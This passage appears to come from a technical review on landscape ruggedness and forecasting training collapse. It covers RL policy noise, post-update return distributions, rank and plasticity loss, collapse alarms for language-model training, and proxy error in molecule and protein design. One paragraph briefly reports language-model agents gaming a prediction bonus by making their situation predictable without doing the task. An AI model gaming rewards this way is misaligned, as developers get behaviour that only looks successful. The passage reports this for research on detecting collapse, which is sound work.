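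### Smoothing by policy noise

An obvious objection to the theory is that most policies are random during training. A typical policy for continuous control calculates an average action μ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, so the method optimises an average over nearby actions. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, took up this point themselves. If Q(a) is the expected return after taking action a in some state, the policy's expected return there is

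$$L(\mu,\sigma^2)=\int Q(a)\,\frac{e^{-\|a-\mu\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{m/2}}\,da$$

where m is the number of dimensions of the action. This is also the formula for how heat spreads from a starting temperature Q over a time σ². Heat flow quickly evens out fine detail. A ripple of wavelength w in Q keeps a fraction $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/w^2}$ of its height. With σ = 0.05, a ripple of wavelength 0.1 shrinks to less than 1% of its height, while one of wavelength 0.5 keeps 82%. The averaged landscape has a gradient even if Q has none, which may explain why these methods work at all on chaotic tasks.

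However, the method now optimises a different objective. Noise removes narrow peaks along with ripples, and the best policy may lie on one of those peaks. Reducing σ during training restores the original objective and its roughness. The method is also not guaranteed to reach a good policy, because the argument treats each state separately and the gradients from different states can cancel out.

Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off by training a hopper to stand at four levels of noise, with five runs at each. Training was unstable at σ = 0.005 and σ = 5, but worked well at 0.05 and 0.5. The task and its noiseless return landscape were the same every time, so no measure of that landscape's ruggedness could have predicted all four results. A forecast would have to account for the noise level, much as forecasts for genetic algorithms have to account for crossover. The landscape was also rough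 around the starting policy but smooth around the trained one at σ = 0.05, so a measurement at the start did not describe the region that training reached.

Wang and colleagues' other main example is a quadrotor that has to balance in a vertical plane. Its two propellers must push equally hard or it flips over, so the best policy sits on a very narrow spike even though the dynamics are not chaotic. When they started training at the best policy, return fell after one round of updates and never recovered.

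### What later work has revised

The popular explanation of PPO is that it limits how far each update changes the policy, and Sullivan and colleagues took their results to support this. Clipping is meant to enforce the limit. Once an action's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, usually 20%, the objective gives no reward for changing it further in that direction. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, found that standard PPO regularly exceeded this limit on the hopper task. PPO with a single pass over each batch of data and a basic policy gradient method both stayed within the limit, but learned less well than standard PPO.

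They attribute PPO's advantage to its value network, which predicts the return from each state. A policy gradient method uses these predictions to judge which actions did better than expected. PPO updates the value network many times per batch, whereas the basic method, which they say some papers call A2C, updates it once. With 50 or more updates per batch, the basic method matched PPO on three simulated robots and beat it on two others, with five runs per task. However, the basic method had a higher learning rate than PPO on four of the five robots, including the two where PPO lost. PPO did much better on those two with different settings. The result may overstate the basic method's lead, but it shows that clipping is not necessary for good performance on these tasks.

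A2C and PPO differ in how well they train their value networks, so the difference between their results in the cliff test is not good evidence that clipping protects a policy from cliffs. The difference between cliff and non-cliff checkpoints within A2C does not depend on whether clipping has this effect.

In the 2025 theory, a rough landscape may do harm by making the value network's predictions out of date, even if no single step goes over an edge. After a policy update of size β, the true return can change by an amount proportional to $\beta^{\alpha}$, while one update of the same size changes the value network's prediction only in proportion to β. If the constants are equal and β = 0.001, the value network needs one update to keep up when α = 1, but about 32 on a rougher landscape with α = 0.5. The constants are unknown in real tasks, so the formula cannot be used to calculate in advance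 how many updates will be enough. Wang and colleagues restrict their conclusions to continuous control and make no claim about language models.

Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, tested whether a smoother training objective leads to better policies. They compared DQN, which learns the expected return of each action, with QRDQN, which learns the whole distribution of returns, on four chaotic tasks with six runs each. On a simple one-dimensional system and in a simulated ocean current, the training error varied more smoothly across states for QRDQN than for DQN. QRDQN's final return was clearly better on the two tasks in which a swimmer had to reach a goal through chaotic currents. On the other two, where the policy gradually suppresses the chaos, the improvement was slight or inconsistent. Rudd-Jones and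 colleagues caution that a smoother objective does not guarantee better final performance.

PPO learned about five times faster than either method and reached the highest return on all but one task. Rudd-Jones and colleagues see this as consistent with policy noise smoothing the return landscape. But they did not vary the noise, and their experiments focused on discrete actions, to which the heat-flow argument for Gaussian noise does not directly apply.

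Flatness may matter more for robustness than for the speed of learning. According to *Flat-RLVR* (2026), Lee and Yoon found in 2025 that training towards flatter regions of the return landscape produced policies that coped better with disturbed actions, states and rewards. This evidence comes from an intervention, but it concerns how finished policies handle disturbances, not whether training will collapse.

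Researchers still use landscape plots to diagnose training problems. *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies them to four variants of one algorithm and reports that a small error in the value network does not always mean a good policy. None of these later papers repeats the comparison of cliff and non-cliff checkpoints, with or without matched starting returns. A fall in return can also have causes other than a cliff, including noise in the return around a single policy.

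## Return noise around a policy and the prediction of policy collapse

At each checkpoint, Sullivan and colleagues measured return along a single gradient direction, estimated from a million steps. In ordinary training, each update uses a small random sample of experience, so its effect on return depends partly on chance. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured how much the return after one update varies and found that a single update can cut a high-return policy's return by more than half.

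### A thousand updates from one policy

The researchers started with a policy's parameters θ, drew a random minibatch X of experience, applied the training algorithm's usual update u, and ran the new policy for up to 1,000 time steps. They then went back to θ and repeated this with another minibatch. If J is the return of a policy, the return after one random update is

$$Y=J(u(\theta,X))$$

and the distribution of Y is the post-update return distribution. The simulator and the policies were deterministic and the starting state was fixed, so all the variation came from the updates.

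To describe the bad outcomes, Rahn and colleagues used the left-tail probability,

$$\mathrm{LTP}=P\left[0\le Y<\tfrac12\,\mathrm{mode}(Y)\right]$$

where the mode is the most common return. If most updates lead to a return of about 4,000, but 30 out of 1,000 lead to less than 2,000, the left-tail probability is 3%.

They applied 1,000 updates to each of 600 policies, taken from 20 training runs each of PPO and two other algorithms, TD3 and SAC, which learn from stored experience. The main tasks involved controlling four simulated robots: an ant, a cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker. Policies with similar average returns after an update often had very different left tails. The share of updates that did serious damage ranged from almost none for some policies to about 10% for others. In one pair of hopper policies with similar returns, the policy with the heavy tail had a curved gait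 that was sometimes faster but more likely to fail.

Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing episodes from the same neighbourhood, using ten TD3 policies per task. Failures usually came from a single misstep, and until then the robot earned reward at almost the same rate as in the successful episodes. After the misstep, the walker fell over, which ended the episode. The cheetah got stuck in a position that earned little reward, although it sometimes recovered.

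A smooth training loss does not prevent noisy returns. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) studied behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns to imitate another policy's actions. The imitation loss varied by less than 1% of its range between nearby checkpoints, while the reward changed sharply. Rahn and colleagues also cloned TD3 policies and found that the copies were no more stable than the originals on average. The average returns of originals and copies correlated at 0.75 to 0.995 across the four tasks. Their left-tail probabilities correlated at 0.98 for the cheetah but only 0.22 for the walker, so a copy could have a similar average return to the original but be much more or less fragile. Some of that difference may come from the updates, because the copies received imitation updates and the originals received TD3 updates.

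### Moving to a more stable policy

Rahn and colleagues next asked whether a region of low return lies between noisy policies and stable ones. They evaluated policies at points on the straight line between two policies' parameters. For each task they used 500 pairs of policies from the same training run and 500 pairs from different runs, with 100 points per pair. Return fell below 10% of the worse endpoint's return far less often for pairs from the same run than for pairs from different runs. In the examples they plotted, policies from the same run had no region of low return between them, even when they were at least 100,000 training steps apart.

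This suggested that training could reach a more stable policy without first getting worse. To test this, they modified TD3 to reject some updates. Before accepting an update, the procedure estimated the new policy's post-update return distribution and compared it with the current policy's. It discarded the update if the average of the worst 10% of returns had fallen too far. They did not use the left-tail probability because it can be small for a policy with a very low return, simply because that return has little room to fall.

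After 40 gradient steps, the left-tail probability had improved more with rejection than with ordinary TD3. The experiment covered at least ten starting policies per task, with five runs per policy. But 40 steps is a tiny part of a training run, and each decision to accept or reject an update requires many trial updates and episodes.

In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) tested rejection over whole PPO runs of 60 million steps on the same four robots. They compared it with a method that needs less computation, in which the value network predicts a distribution of returns and training penalises heavy-tailed distributions. The table gives the standard deviation of the return after one update, averaged over ten runs.

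| Task | PPO | PPO with rejection | Tail penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker | 799 | 643 | 196 |
| Cheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |

Rejection reduced the noise by 12% to 20% on three tasks but increased it by 40% on the cheetah. The tail penalty reduced it by about three quarters on the hopper and walker, and increased it by 56% on the cheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how well the value network's predictions correlate with the returns after updates. The correlation was 0.74 for the cheetah and between 0.20 and 0.50 for the others. This explanation needs more evidence, because it rests on four tasks, only one of which had a strong correlation.

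### Does the noise forecast collapse?

The left-tail probability predicts the result of the next update almost by definition, but policy collapse is a lasting fall in return. If every bad update caused permanent damage, a policy with a left-tail probability of 10% would have a 99.5% chance of collapsing within 50 updates. The TD3 runs that Rahn and colleagues studied lasted a million steps and still produced policies with high returns at late checkpoints. So most of the falls were probably brief, and later updates probably moved the policy back to parameters that gave high returns.

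Rahn and colleagues' interpolation examples also show that a noisy policy is not always about to collapse. In some pairs of policies from the same run, the noisier policy came first, and the run later reached a more stable policy with a similar return. They chose these pairs because the returns were similar, so the examples cannot show how often this happens.

The return distribution might still contain information about collapse that the current return does not. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) describes an experiment on the simulated cheetah in which a single sudden increase in the learning rate permanently ruined PPO's policy. SAC and TD3 had comparable returns before the same disturbance but remained stable. Return alone was not enough to identify the fragile policy, though knowing which algorithm trained each policy would have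 been.

Rahn and colleagues ask whether their measure could indicate when it is safe to keep optimising a policy, but neither they nor Jabs and colleagues test this. A test would check whether, among checkpoints with equal returns from new runs, those with heavier left tails collapsed more often over, say, the next 100,000 steps. It would also have to define noise in advance. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) uses the width of a neighbourhood, defined as the size of perturbation at which half of 64 altered copies can no longer do the task. Neighbourhoods found by evolution strategies were 2.2 to 5.7 times as wide as PPO's, depending on the thresholds used to calculate the width.

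### Loss of rank and plasticity

Other researchers look for signs of collapse inside the policy's network. In *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), Moalla, Miele and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five runs per setting. They measured the rank of the last hidden layer, which is the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in its output across states. A network with a rank of 1 can distinguish states only by position along a single line.

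They also measured plasticity, a network's ability to learn something new. At various points in training, they trained a copy of the network for a fixed number of steps to imitate a randomly initialised network. If later copies did worse, the network had lost plasticity.

Rank declined in five of the six games and performance collapsed in three, so in at least two games rank declined without a collapse during the experiment. The inputs to the last layer's activation function grew in all six games, so their growth alone could not distinguish the games where performance collapsed. Rank fell to very low values at about the same time as performance collapsed, and the loss of plasticity rose sharply around then too. Moalla and colleagues do not give the interval between the warning and the collapse. They say that rank and performance are linked mainly around the collapse, although rank starts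 to decline earlier.

The link is at least plausibly causal, because low rank can defeat PPO's clipping, which limits the effect of each state's own update but not the effect of other states' updates. Suppose only one unit in the last layer still works, and its output is 1 in state x and 2 in state y. The policy chooses between two actions, each with a probability of 0.5, and an update favours the first action in both states. Clipping is meant to stop that action's probability from rising above 0.6 in either state. The probability reaches 0.6 first in y, but it is then still about 0.55 in x, so x continues to push the shared parameters in the same direction. By the time the probability in x reaches 0.6, the probability in y has risen to 0.69.

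Moalla and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a penalty for large changes in the inputs to the hidden layer's activation function during an update. Networks with the penalty had higher rank and exceeded the clipping limits less. On the games Phoenix and NameThisGame, where collapse had been common, no run with the penalty collapsed. This is good evidence that the network's internal state matters, but weaker evidence that rank in particular does, because the penalty also limits how far each update can change the policy.

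Collapse also occurs when training continues for a long time. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on the ant for 50 million steps in each of 30 runs. Average return rose for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units became inactive, its rank fell and its weights kept growing. The study does not report how early any of these changes would have warned of the collapse, and a steadily rising quantity gives no obvious point at which to raise an alarm.

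Two remedies worked much better than standard PPO. L2 regularisation, which pulls weights towards zero, reduced the decline. Return kept improving when a little L2 regularisation was combined with continual backpropagation, which occasionally resets a few of the least-used units. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* attributes the benefit to small weights and renewed variety among units.

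### Adam's settings

Another explanation concerns Adam, the optimiser that most of these experiments use. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. By default, the first average covers roughly the last 10 steps and the second roughly the last 1,000. If gradients suddenly become ten times larger and keep pointing the same way, the numerator adjusts much faster than the denominator, and ten steps later Adam's updates are nearly five times their usual size. If both averages covered about 10 steps, the updates would be slightly smaller than usual.

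Gradients change often in reinforcement learning because a new policy visits new states. Earlier work by Dohare and colleagues therefore recommended that both of Adam's averages cover the same number of steps. This helps, but it doesn't reliably prevent collapse. In Dohare and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the ant had to adapt to a change in friction every two million steps. Over 100 runs, a specially tuned Adam made PPO's failure less severe, but performance still got much worse after several changes. Moalla and colleagues tried equal averaging periods and also resetting the averages for every new batch of experience. Both increased rank on Atari games, but neither was enough to prevent collapse. In a small project, *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024), a policy trained with equal averaging periods learned faster than the alternatives and then collapsed quickly.

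Changing the optimiser more substantially has worked better. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits the size of the weights, and PPO then kept improving on robot tasks where it had previously collapsed. The KL divergence between successive policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ, increased during these runs with ordinary Adam but stayed small with weight clipping. The experiment shows only tasks where PPO collapsed, so we cannot tell from it whether KL divergence also increases on tasks where PPO does not collapse. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) replaces Adam with adaptive UPGD and reports that average performance over 40 runs kept improving.

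Because these experiments are interventions, they don't establish how accurately anyone could predict which run will collapse next.

### Alarms tested on new runs

Two studies from 2026 tested internal signals on runs that had not been used to design the alarm. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) examines SAC with many updates per step of experience, where the value network's predictions can grow out of control. Networks could recover from a loss of rank but not from this growth. The study tests early growth in the predictions as a warning sign, leaving out one training run at a time, and then uses the warning to stop runs early. This stopping rule saved compute only in the configurations for which the researchers had calibrated it, and it stopped some runs unnecessarily while missing others it should have stopped. The results support using a calibrated alarm but suggest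 that falling rank alone would be a poor one for this algorithm.

*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports a failure with agents that plan using a learned model of their environment. A measure of how observable reward is in that model had a correlation of −0.71 with the agent's performance in the first run, but the correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.32 across eight later runs. A researcher who had seen only the first run could easily have reported a promising early warning. Five of the eight later runs collapsed, and in three of those the measure reached its lowest point near the start of training, so it gave no useful turning point before the collapse. The researchers also designed an alarm using 19 runs, but it failed when they applied it unchanged to new ones.

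### Language models

Language models can also collapse during reinforcement learning. One common method, GRPO, generates several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely. Researchers define collapse in different ways. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), a reasoning model has collapsed if its answers become very short and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for at least 200 consecutive training steps.

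The most popular warning sign is entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next words and low when it is nearly certain of one. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook, most failed runs show warnings 30 to 100 steps before reward visibly falls, though this range is a rule of thumb, not a measured success rate. Warnings include a steady decline in entropy from about 0.4 to below 0.05, a loss of variation in reward between responses, and sudden increases in KL divergence or gradient size. The handbook sensibly advises setting the alarm thresholds before the run.

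*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) provides a more direct test. The researchers trained language-model agents with extra reward for accurate predictions, which the agents could earn by making their situation more predictable without doing the task well. An alarm for collapse went off when entropy had declined, the prediction score was at least 0.95, and episodes were at least 95% of their maximum length. The researchers set these thresholds using four runs that had collapsed, then applied the alarm to other runs.

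The alarm detected all three of the new collapses caused by the extra reward, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance. It gave at most one false alarm among 11 healthy training set-ups. Even 13 steps would be enough to stop training and keep an earlier checkpoint, which matters because the collapsed policies did not recover. However, with only three collapses to test it on, its true detection rate could be as low as 37% (at 95% confidence). The alarm also needs a prediction score that most training runs do not have.

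An alarm based only on falling entropy would miss some kinds of collapse. In *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025), the entropy of a cybersecurity agent's policy fell before its return did. But entropy was high when Moalla and colleagues' Atari policies collapsed, because inactive units made the policies choose actions almost at random in every state. Entropy can also rise sharply in language models, as it did in *LongCat-Next* (2026).

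The problem in *LongCat-Next* was a mismatch between two programs. Developers usually generate responses with one program, which is designed for speed, and calculate gradients with another. Both load the same parameters, but differences in rounding and in the order of calculations can give the same word slightly different probabilities. If the training program assigns it probability p and the generating program assigns it q, the mismatch ratio is

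$$k=\frac{p}{q}$$

as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it. A ratio of 1 means that the programs agree. In *LongCat-Next*, a few words, or even a single one, in a response could have a q above 0.4 and a p as low as 0.01, which gives a ratio of 0.025 or less. For most words in the same response, the probabilities differed by only about 0.001. An average over the whole response could therefore hide the words that caused the damage.

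The number of responses with such words rose together with entropy and gradient size, so mismatch was a concurrent signal. *LongCat-Next* does not report how many steps of warning the mismatch gave. Standard corrections that reweight the data delayed the rise in entropy by only a few steps. The developers instead used strict filters to keep the affected data out of training.

There is stronger evidence that mismatch can cause collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares ordinary training with a version in which the training and inference programs produce exactly the same probabilities. It finds that small numerical differences can cause collapse on their own. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes during training and proposes adjusting the learning rate to control it. If so, a measurement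 at the start of a run may not predict the mismatch later.

Training settings can sometimes predict collapse without any measurement of the model. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, a penalty on the length of incorrect answers was a good predictor of collapse. Every set-up with the penalty eventually collapsed, although one run without it did too. Larger penalties tended to bring collapse sooner, but there were exceptions, so the size of the penalty was a poor predictor of when a run would collapse.

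*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found much more regular timing when training used responses from older versions of the model. With the other settings fixed, three runs of an eight-billion-parameter model collapsed after a number of steps t that satisfied

$$t=\frac{0.000064}{\eta}$$

where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0000002, this gives 320 steps. The formula does not hold at every learning rate, however. At half that rate it would predict collapse at step 640, but the run remained stable throughout the period shown.

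The study also measured whether gradients pointed in similar directions. In the run that collapsed at step 320, this alignment stayed close to its level in stable runs and rose sharply only around the collapse. The learning rate was known before the run began, so a measure of the return landscape would be useful only if it predicted collapse better than such settings do.

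## Rugged objectives and the error of learned proxies in molecule and protein design

In molecule and protein design, researchers usually worry that the optimiser is using an imperfect proxy, although a policy can collapse even when its reward measures exactly what the developers want. Laboratory tests are slow and expensive, so researchers train a model on molecules they have already measured, search for designs that the model scores highly, and make only a few of them. The model's score is the proxy reward and the laboratory measurement is the gold reward, so researchers can compare the two directly.

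A rugged property may be harder for a model to learn, and the model's errors may then lead the optimiser to bad designs. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately.

### Roughness and model error in chemistry

Chemists call it an activity cliff when two very similar molecules have very different properties. Aldeghi, Graff and colleagues (2022), in *Roughness of Molecular Property Landscapes and Its Impact on Modellability*, introduced a roughness index, ROGI, that summarises such differences across a whole dataset. To calculate it, they group the molecules into clusters in which no two are farther apart than a threshold t, and replace each molecule's value with its cluster's average. As t rises, the clusters merge and the standard deviation of the values falls from σ₀ to zero. It falls early if close neighbours have very different values. With distances and values scaled to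 lie between 0 and 1, the index is

$$\mathrm{ROGI}=\int_0^1 2(\sigma_0-\sigma_t)\,dt$$

Suppose a dataset has two pairs of molecules. The molecules in each pair are 0.1 apart, and the pairs are 0.8 apart. If both molecules in one pair have a value of 0 and both in the other have a value of 1, averaging within pairs changes nothing and the ROGI is 0.2. If each pair contains one 0 and one 1, averaging within pairs at t = 0.1 removes all the variation and the ROGI is 0.9.

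Aldeghi and colleagues compared ROGI with the cross-validated error of five kinds of model on 55 datasets. They described the molecules either by fingerprints (2,048-bit strings that record structural fragments) or by 16 descriptors such as molecular weight. The table gives the range of correlations across the five models. RMODI is an older index that compares molecules with their nearest neighbours.

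| Datasets | Description of molecules | ROGI and error | RMODI and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 computed properties of the same 2,000 molecules | Fingerprints | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| | Descriptors | 0.17 to 0.89 | 0.20 to 0.72 |
| 12 on drug absorption, toxicity and similar properties | Fingerprints | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.12 to 0.32 |
| | Descriptors | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.29 to 0.40 |
| 30 on activity against particular proteins | Fingerprints | 0.15 to 0.39 | −0.04 to 0.62 |
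| | Descriptors | 0.56 to 0.89 | −0.05 to 0.53 |

Most of these correlations are very high, but some of the agreement may arise because ROGI and model error both depend on the spread of the values. ROGI cannot exceed 2σ₀, and a model that always predicts the average has an error of exactly σ₀. If a few molecules have extreme values, scaling by the range squeezes the others together, which lowers both ROGI and the error, however rugged the landscape is. The reported errors also appear to be relative to the range, judging by their size. Correlating the errors with σ₀ alone would show how much ROGI's clustering adds.

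Results on yes-or-no properties suggest that class balance affects how ROGI relates to model error. If 2% of molecules are toxic, the standard deviation of the labels (σ₀) is 0.14, so ROGI is at most 0.28, and a model that calls every molecule safe is wrong only 2% of the time. Across 50 datasets with yes-or-no labels, ROGI had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.89 with the share of wrong answers. When Aldeghi and colleagues weighted both classes equally, the correlation became negative, at −0.10 to −0.52.

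The weak results with fingerprints come from the datasets closest to ordinary drug design. Aldeghi and colleagues point out that these datasets hardly differed in roughness or error, which makes a strong correlation difficult. This explanation is reasonable, but a chemist choosing between similar projects would face the same difficulty. With descriptors, ROGI's lowest correlation with error was 0.17. It came from a random forest that could apparently ignore irrelevant descriptors, so the effect of roughness also depends on the model.

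ROGI cannot easily compare different descriptions of the same molecules, because fingerprints usually place molecules farther apart than descriptors do. A revised index, ROGI-XD, tracks progress through the clustering hierarchy instead of raw distance, as *On the limitations of molecular representations* (2026) explains. *Evaluating the roughness of structure-property relationships using pretrained molecular representations* (2023) compares seven descriptions of each dataset and finds strong correlations between ROGI-XD and model error for most properties and models. This is better evidence that roughness matters, because the spread of the property values is the same for all seven descriptions. However, one of the seven consisted of random numbers, and a single extreme case can produce a strong correlation when there are so few points.

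All these tests measure roughness and error on the same labelled molecules. They show that the two are correlated, but not that roughness in an early batch of measurements can predict the error on later ones.

They also do not show that roughness predicts how well an optimiser will do. Aldeghi and colleagues left that question to future work, partly because optimisation depends on whether a property is being maximised or minimised, and ROGI does not. Suppose 10 of 2,000 molecules work. A random choice finds a working molecule about once in 200 tries. If we swap the labels so that only those 10 fail, almost every choice succeeds, but the ROGI and the difficulty of learning the property stay the same.

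### Ruggedness and the accuracy of biological models

*Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (Huang, Zhou and Li, 2025) presents a software package, GraphFLA, that calculates 20 features of biological landscapes. In these landscapes, the candidates are variants of a DNA, RNA or protein sequence, neighbours differ by one mutation, and fitness is a measured property such as binding strength. The features include autocorrelation, FDC and the share of variants that are local optima.

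Others describe epistasis, where the effect of one mutation depends on another. In reciprocal sign epistasis, two mutations might each reduce fitness alone but increase it together. A search that accepts only improvements cannot reach the double mutant through either single mutant.

Huang and colleagues collected 155 landscapes, covering 2.2 million variants, in which researchers had measured essentially every combination of a set of mutations. They used Evo2-7b, a model trained on 9.3 trillion DNA base pairs, to predict fitness, and scored it on each landscape by the rank correlation between predicted and measured values. Ten of the 20 landscape features had an absolute correlation above 0.6 with this score, and another six had one between 0.3 and 0.6. The model did worse on landscapes that were more rugged, had more reciprocal sign epistasis, or contained many mutations with no effect.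 Results were similar after controlling for landscape size.

The 155 landscapes mix DNA, RNA and proteins, so Evo2-7b might be worse at some kinds of molecule that also have rugged landscapes. A further comparison largely avoids this problem by using 5,016 landscapes of the same kind and size, each recording how strongly one protein binds to 32,896 short DNA sequences. Evo2-7b's rank correlation was typically above 0.5 on landscapes where local optima and reciprocal sign epistasis were rare, but it could hardly rank the sequences on landscapes where both were common.

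Measurement noise could still explain part of the pattern. Random errors create false local optima and limit how well any model can match the measurements. Huang and colleagues found that moderate noise barely changed four features of an artificial NK landscape, but that landscape was already rugged. Noise could matter more on smooth landscapes, where Aldeghi and colleagues found that it makes ROGI too high.

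Evo2-7b also differs from the proxies that designers usually optimise because it was trained on DNA sequences, not fitness measurements. Models trained on measurements, such as Kermut, seem to predict better on difficult landscapes. On a set of protein benchmarks, two models without such training, VenusREM and ProSST, outperformed Kermut only on easy landscapes, where FDC was around −0.7. On one landscape with an FDC of 0.23, Kermut's rank correlation was 0.53 higher than VenusREM's. Kermut's own predictions were also best on easy landscapes, so training on measurements reduces the problem but does not remove it.

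To forecast with these features, researchers would have to estimate them from few measurements. Huang and colleagues report that their features are robust to missing data, but when they removed half the variants of the NK landscape at random, its autocorrelation fell from 0.115 to 0.055. In another test, a sample of 1,804 of the 32,768 variants gave fairly accurate values for most of the four features. However, they generated that sample by mutating the global optimum, which a designer would not know.

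### Does a sharp proxy lead to bad designs?

In offline optimisation, researchers have a fixed set of measured designs and cannot make new measurements during the search. They train a model, often called a surrogate, on these measurements and look for the design with the highest predicted value. The search tends to move towards designs unlike the measured ones, and the model may greatly overestimate their quality.

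Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, try to prevent this with a method called IGNITE. If g(x; ω) is the predicted value of design x and ω the model's parameters, they measure the sharpness of the average prediction within a radius ρ as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\bigl|\mathbb{E}_x[g(x;\omega+\delta)]-\mathbb{E}_x[g(x;\omega)]\bigr|\;\approx\;\rho\,\bigl\|\nabla_\omega\mathbb{E}_x[g(x;\omega)]\bigr\|$$

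The approximation on the right, ρ times the length of the gradient, holds when ρ is small. IGNITE trains the model to fit the data while keeping this quantity below a limit. The reasoning is that if a small change in the parameters would turn the model into the true function, and no small change alters the predictions much, then the predictions must already be nearly right.

The argument depends on the true function being that close, which low sharpness does not guarantee. Sharpness in this sense also differs from ruggedness. It concerns changes to the model's parameters, while the optimiser changes the design, so a surrogate could have low sharpness but still vary irregularly between neighbouring designs. Because the formula uses the average prediction, a change that raised half the predictions by 1 and lowered the other half by 1 would not count.

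BOSS, an earlier method from the same group, uses a similar idea. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines a surrogate's sensitivity as the probability that random noise in its parameters changes its average prediction by more than a set amount. BOSS trains the surrogate to keep this probability low, even for the most damaging noise distribution within set bounds.

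Dao and colleagues tested both methods on Design-Bench, a collection of tasks that includes designing the bodies of simulated robots and DNA sequences that bind to a protein. They added each method to 11 existing optimisers. Each optimiser proposed 128 designs, and the score was the true value of the best one. The table gives the gains in percentage points of the normalised score, with the median taken over all cases.

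| Method | Combinations of task and optimiser | Improved | Worse | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS | 66 | 56 | 3 | 0.8 | 30.0 |
| IGNITE | 44 | 35 | 4 | 0.5 | 9.6 |

The penalties helped far more often than they hurt, but most gains were small. The 30-point gain, from 0.664 to 0.964, is doubtful. It came from the optimiser REINFORCE on TF-Bind-10, a DNA task. With the same optimiser and task, a variant of BOSS gained only 0.7 points and IGNITE gained 3.5. The group's later paper describes 0.705, far below 0.964, as a new record for that task. BOSS's second-largest gain, 9.4 points, came from runs whose scores had a standard deviation of more than 90 points.

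The researchers also used true scores on some of the benchmark tasks to choose settings for both methods, so the gains could be smaller on a new problem. For BOSS, though, they report that a procedure using only the offline data gave the same settings.

Some of IGNITE's benefit may come from regularisation in general. Its largest gain was 9.6 points, but ordinary penalties on parameter size gained 4.2 and 5.2 points on the same task with the same optimiser. IGNITE still beat these penalties, and a method that reduces the sharpness of the training loss, in most comparisons.

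With two of the optimisers, designs were better without BOSS at first but worse after more search steps, which fits the idea that BOSS reduces overoptimisation. A short search stays near the measured designs, where the surrogate is fairly accurate, so limiting the surrogate's sensitivity brings little benefit and may make it fit the data less well.

### Reducing sharpness and forecasting failure

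Because these experiments are interventions, they do not show whether a surrogate's measured sharpness predicts which searches will fail. To test that, researchers would need to train many surrogates without the penalty, measure each one's sharpness before the search, and check whether the sharper ones led to worse designs on new tasks.

The few sharpness measurements that Dao and colleagues report do not suggest a simple relationship between reducing sharpness and improving designs. On TF-Bind-10, they measured the surrogate's sharpness at the designs each optimiser found. IGNITE reduced it by just over 40% for both REINFORCE (from 0.24 to 0.14) and gradient ascent (from 1.07 to 0.63). But REINFORCE gained 3.5 points and gradient ascent only 0.2, although gradient ascent had started with a much sharper surrogate. A sharpness limit of 0.1 worked best, and higher or lower limits could make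 designs worse than no penalty. When the limit was too low, this was probably because the surrogate no longer fitted the data.

The surrogate's error is a more direct measure than its sharpness. Dao and colleagues found on two DNA tasks that surrogates trained with BOSS predicted unseen designs more accurately, and that lower error led to better final designs. But they compared only two optimisers, and measuring this error requires the true values of designs outside the training data.

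Average error also doesn't account for selection. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed. The surrogate will overestimate the design with the highest prediction by about 3.2 standard deviations on average, and by more if the errors have a heavier tail. Two surrogates with the same average error can therefore mislead an optimiser by different amounts.

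*Improving Protein Optimization with Smoothed Fitness Landscapes* (2023) comes closer to studying ruggedness in the usual sense, because it smooths predicted fitness across related protein sequences. Smoothing improved several optimisers, some of them threefold, on two proteins, which is stronger evidence that the shape of the proxy landscape matters. However, the researchers had to choose the amount of smoothing, and they suggest that future work find a way to set it from an approximation of the landscape. Until someone does, designers cannot use a measurement of roughness to determine how much smoothing a new protein needs.

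### Connecting ruggedness to the final design

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closest to testing the whole chain. They simulated directed evolution, in which protein engineers repeatedly mutate a protein and keep the better variants, on 20 landscapes with 8,000 or 160,000 possible variants. They compared a greedy search with several methods that train a model on measured variants and use it to choose which to test next, and ran each method from 100 random starting points.

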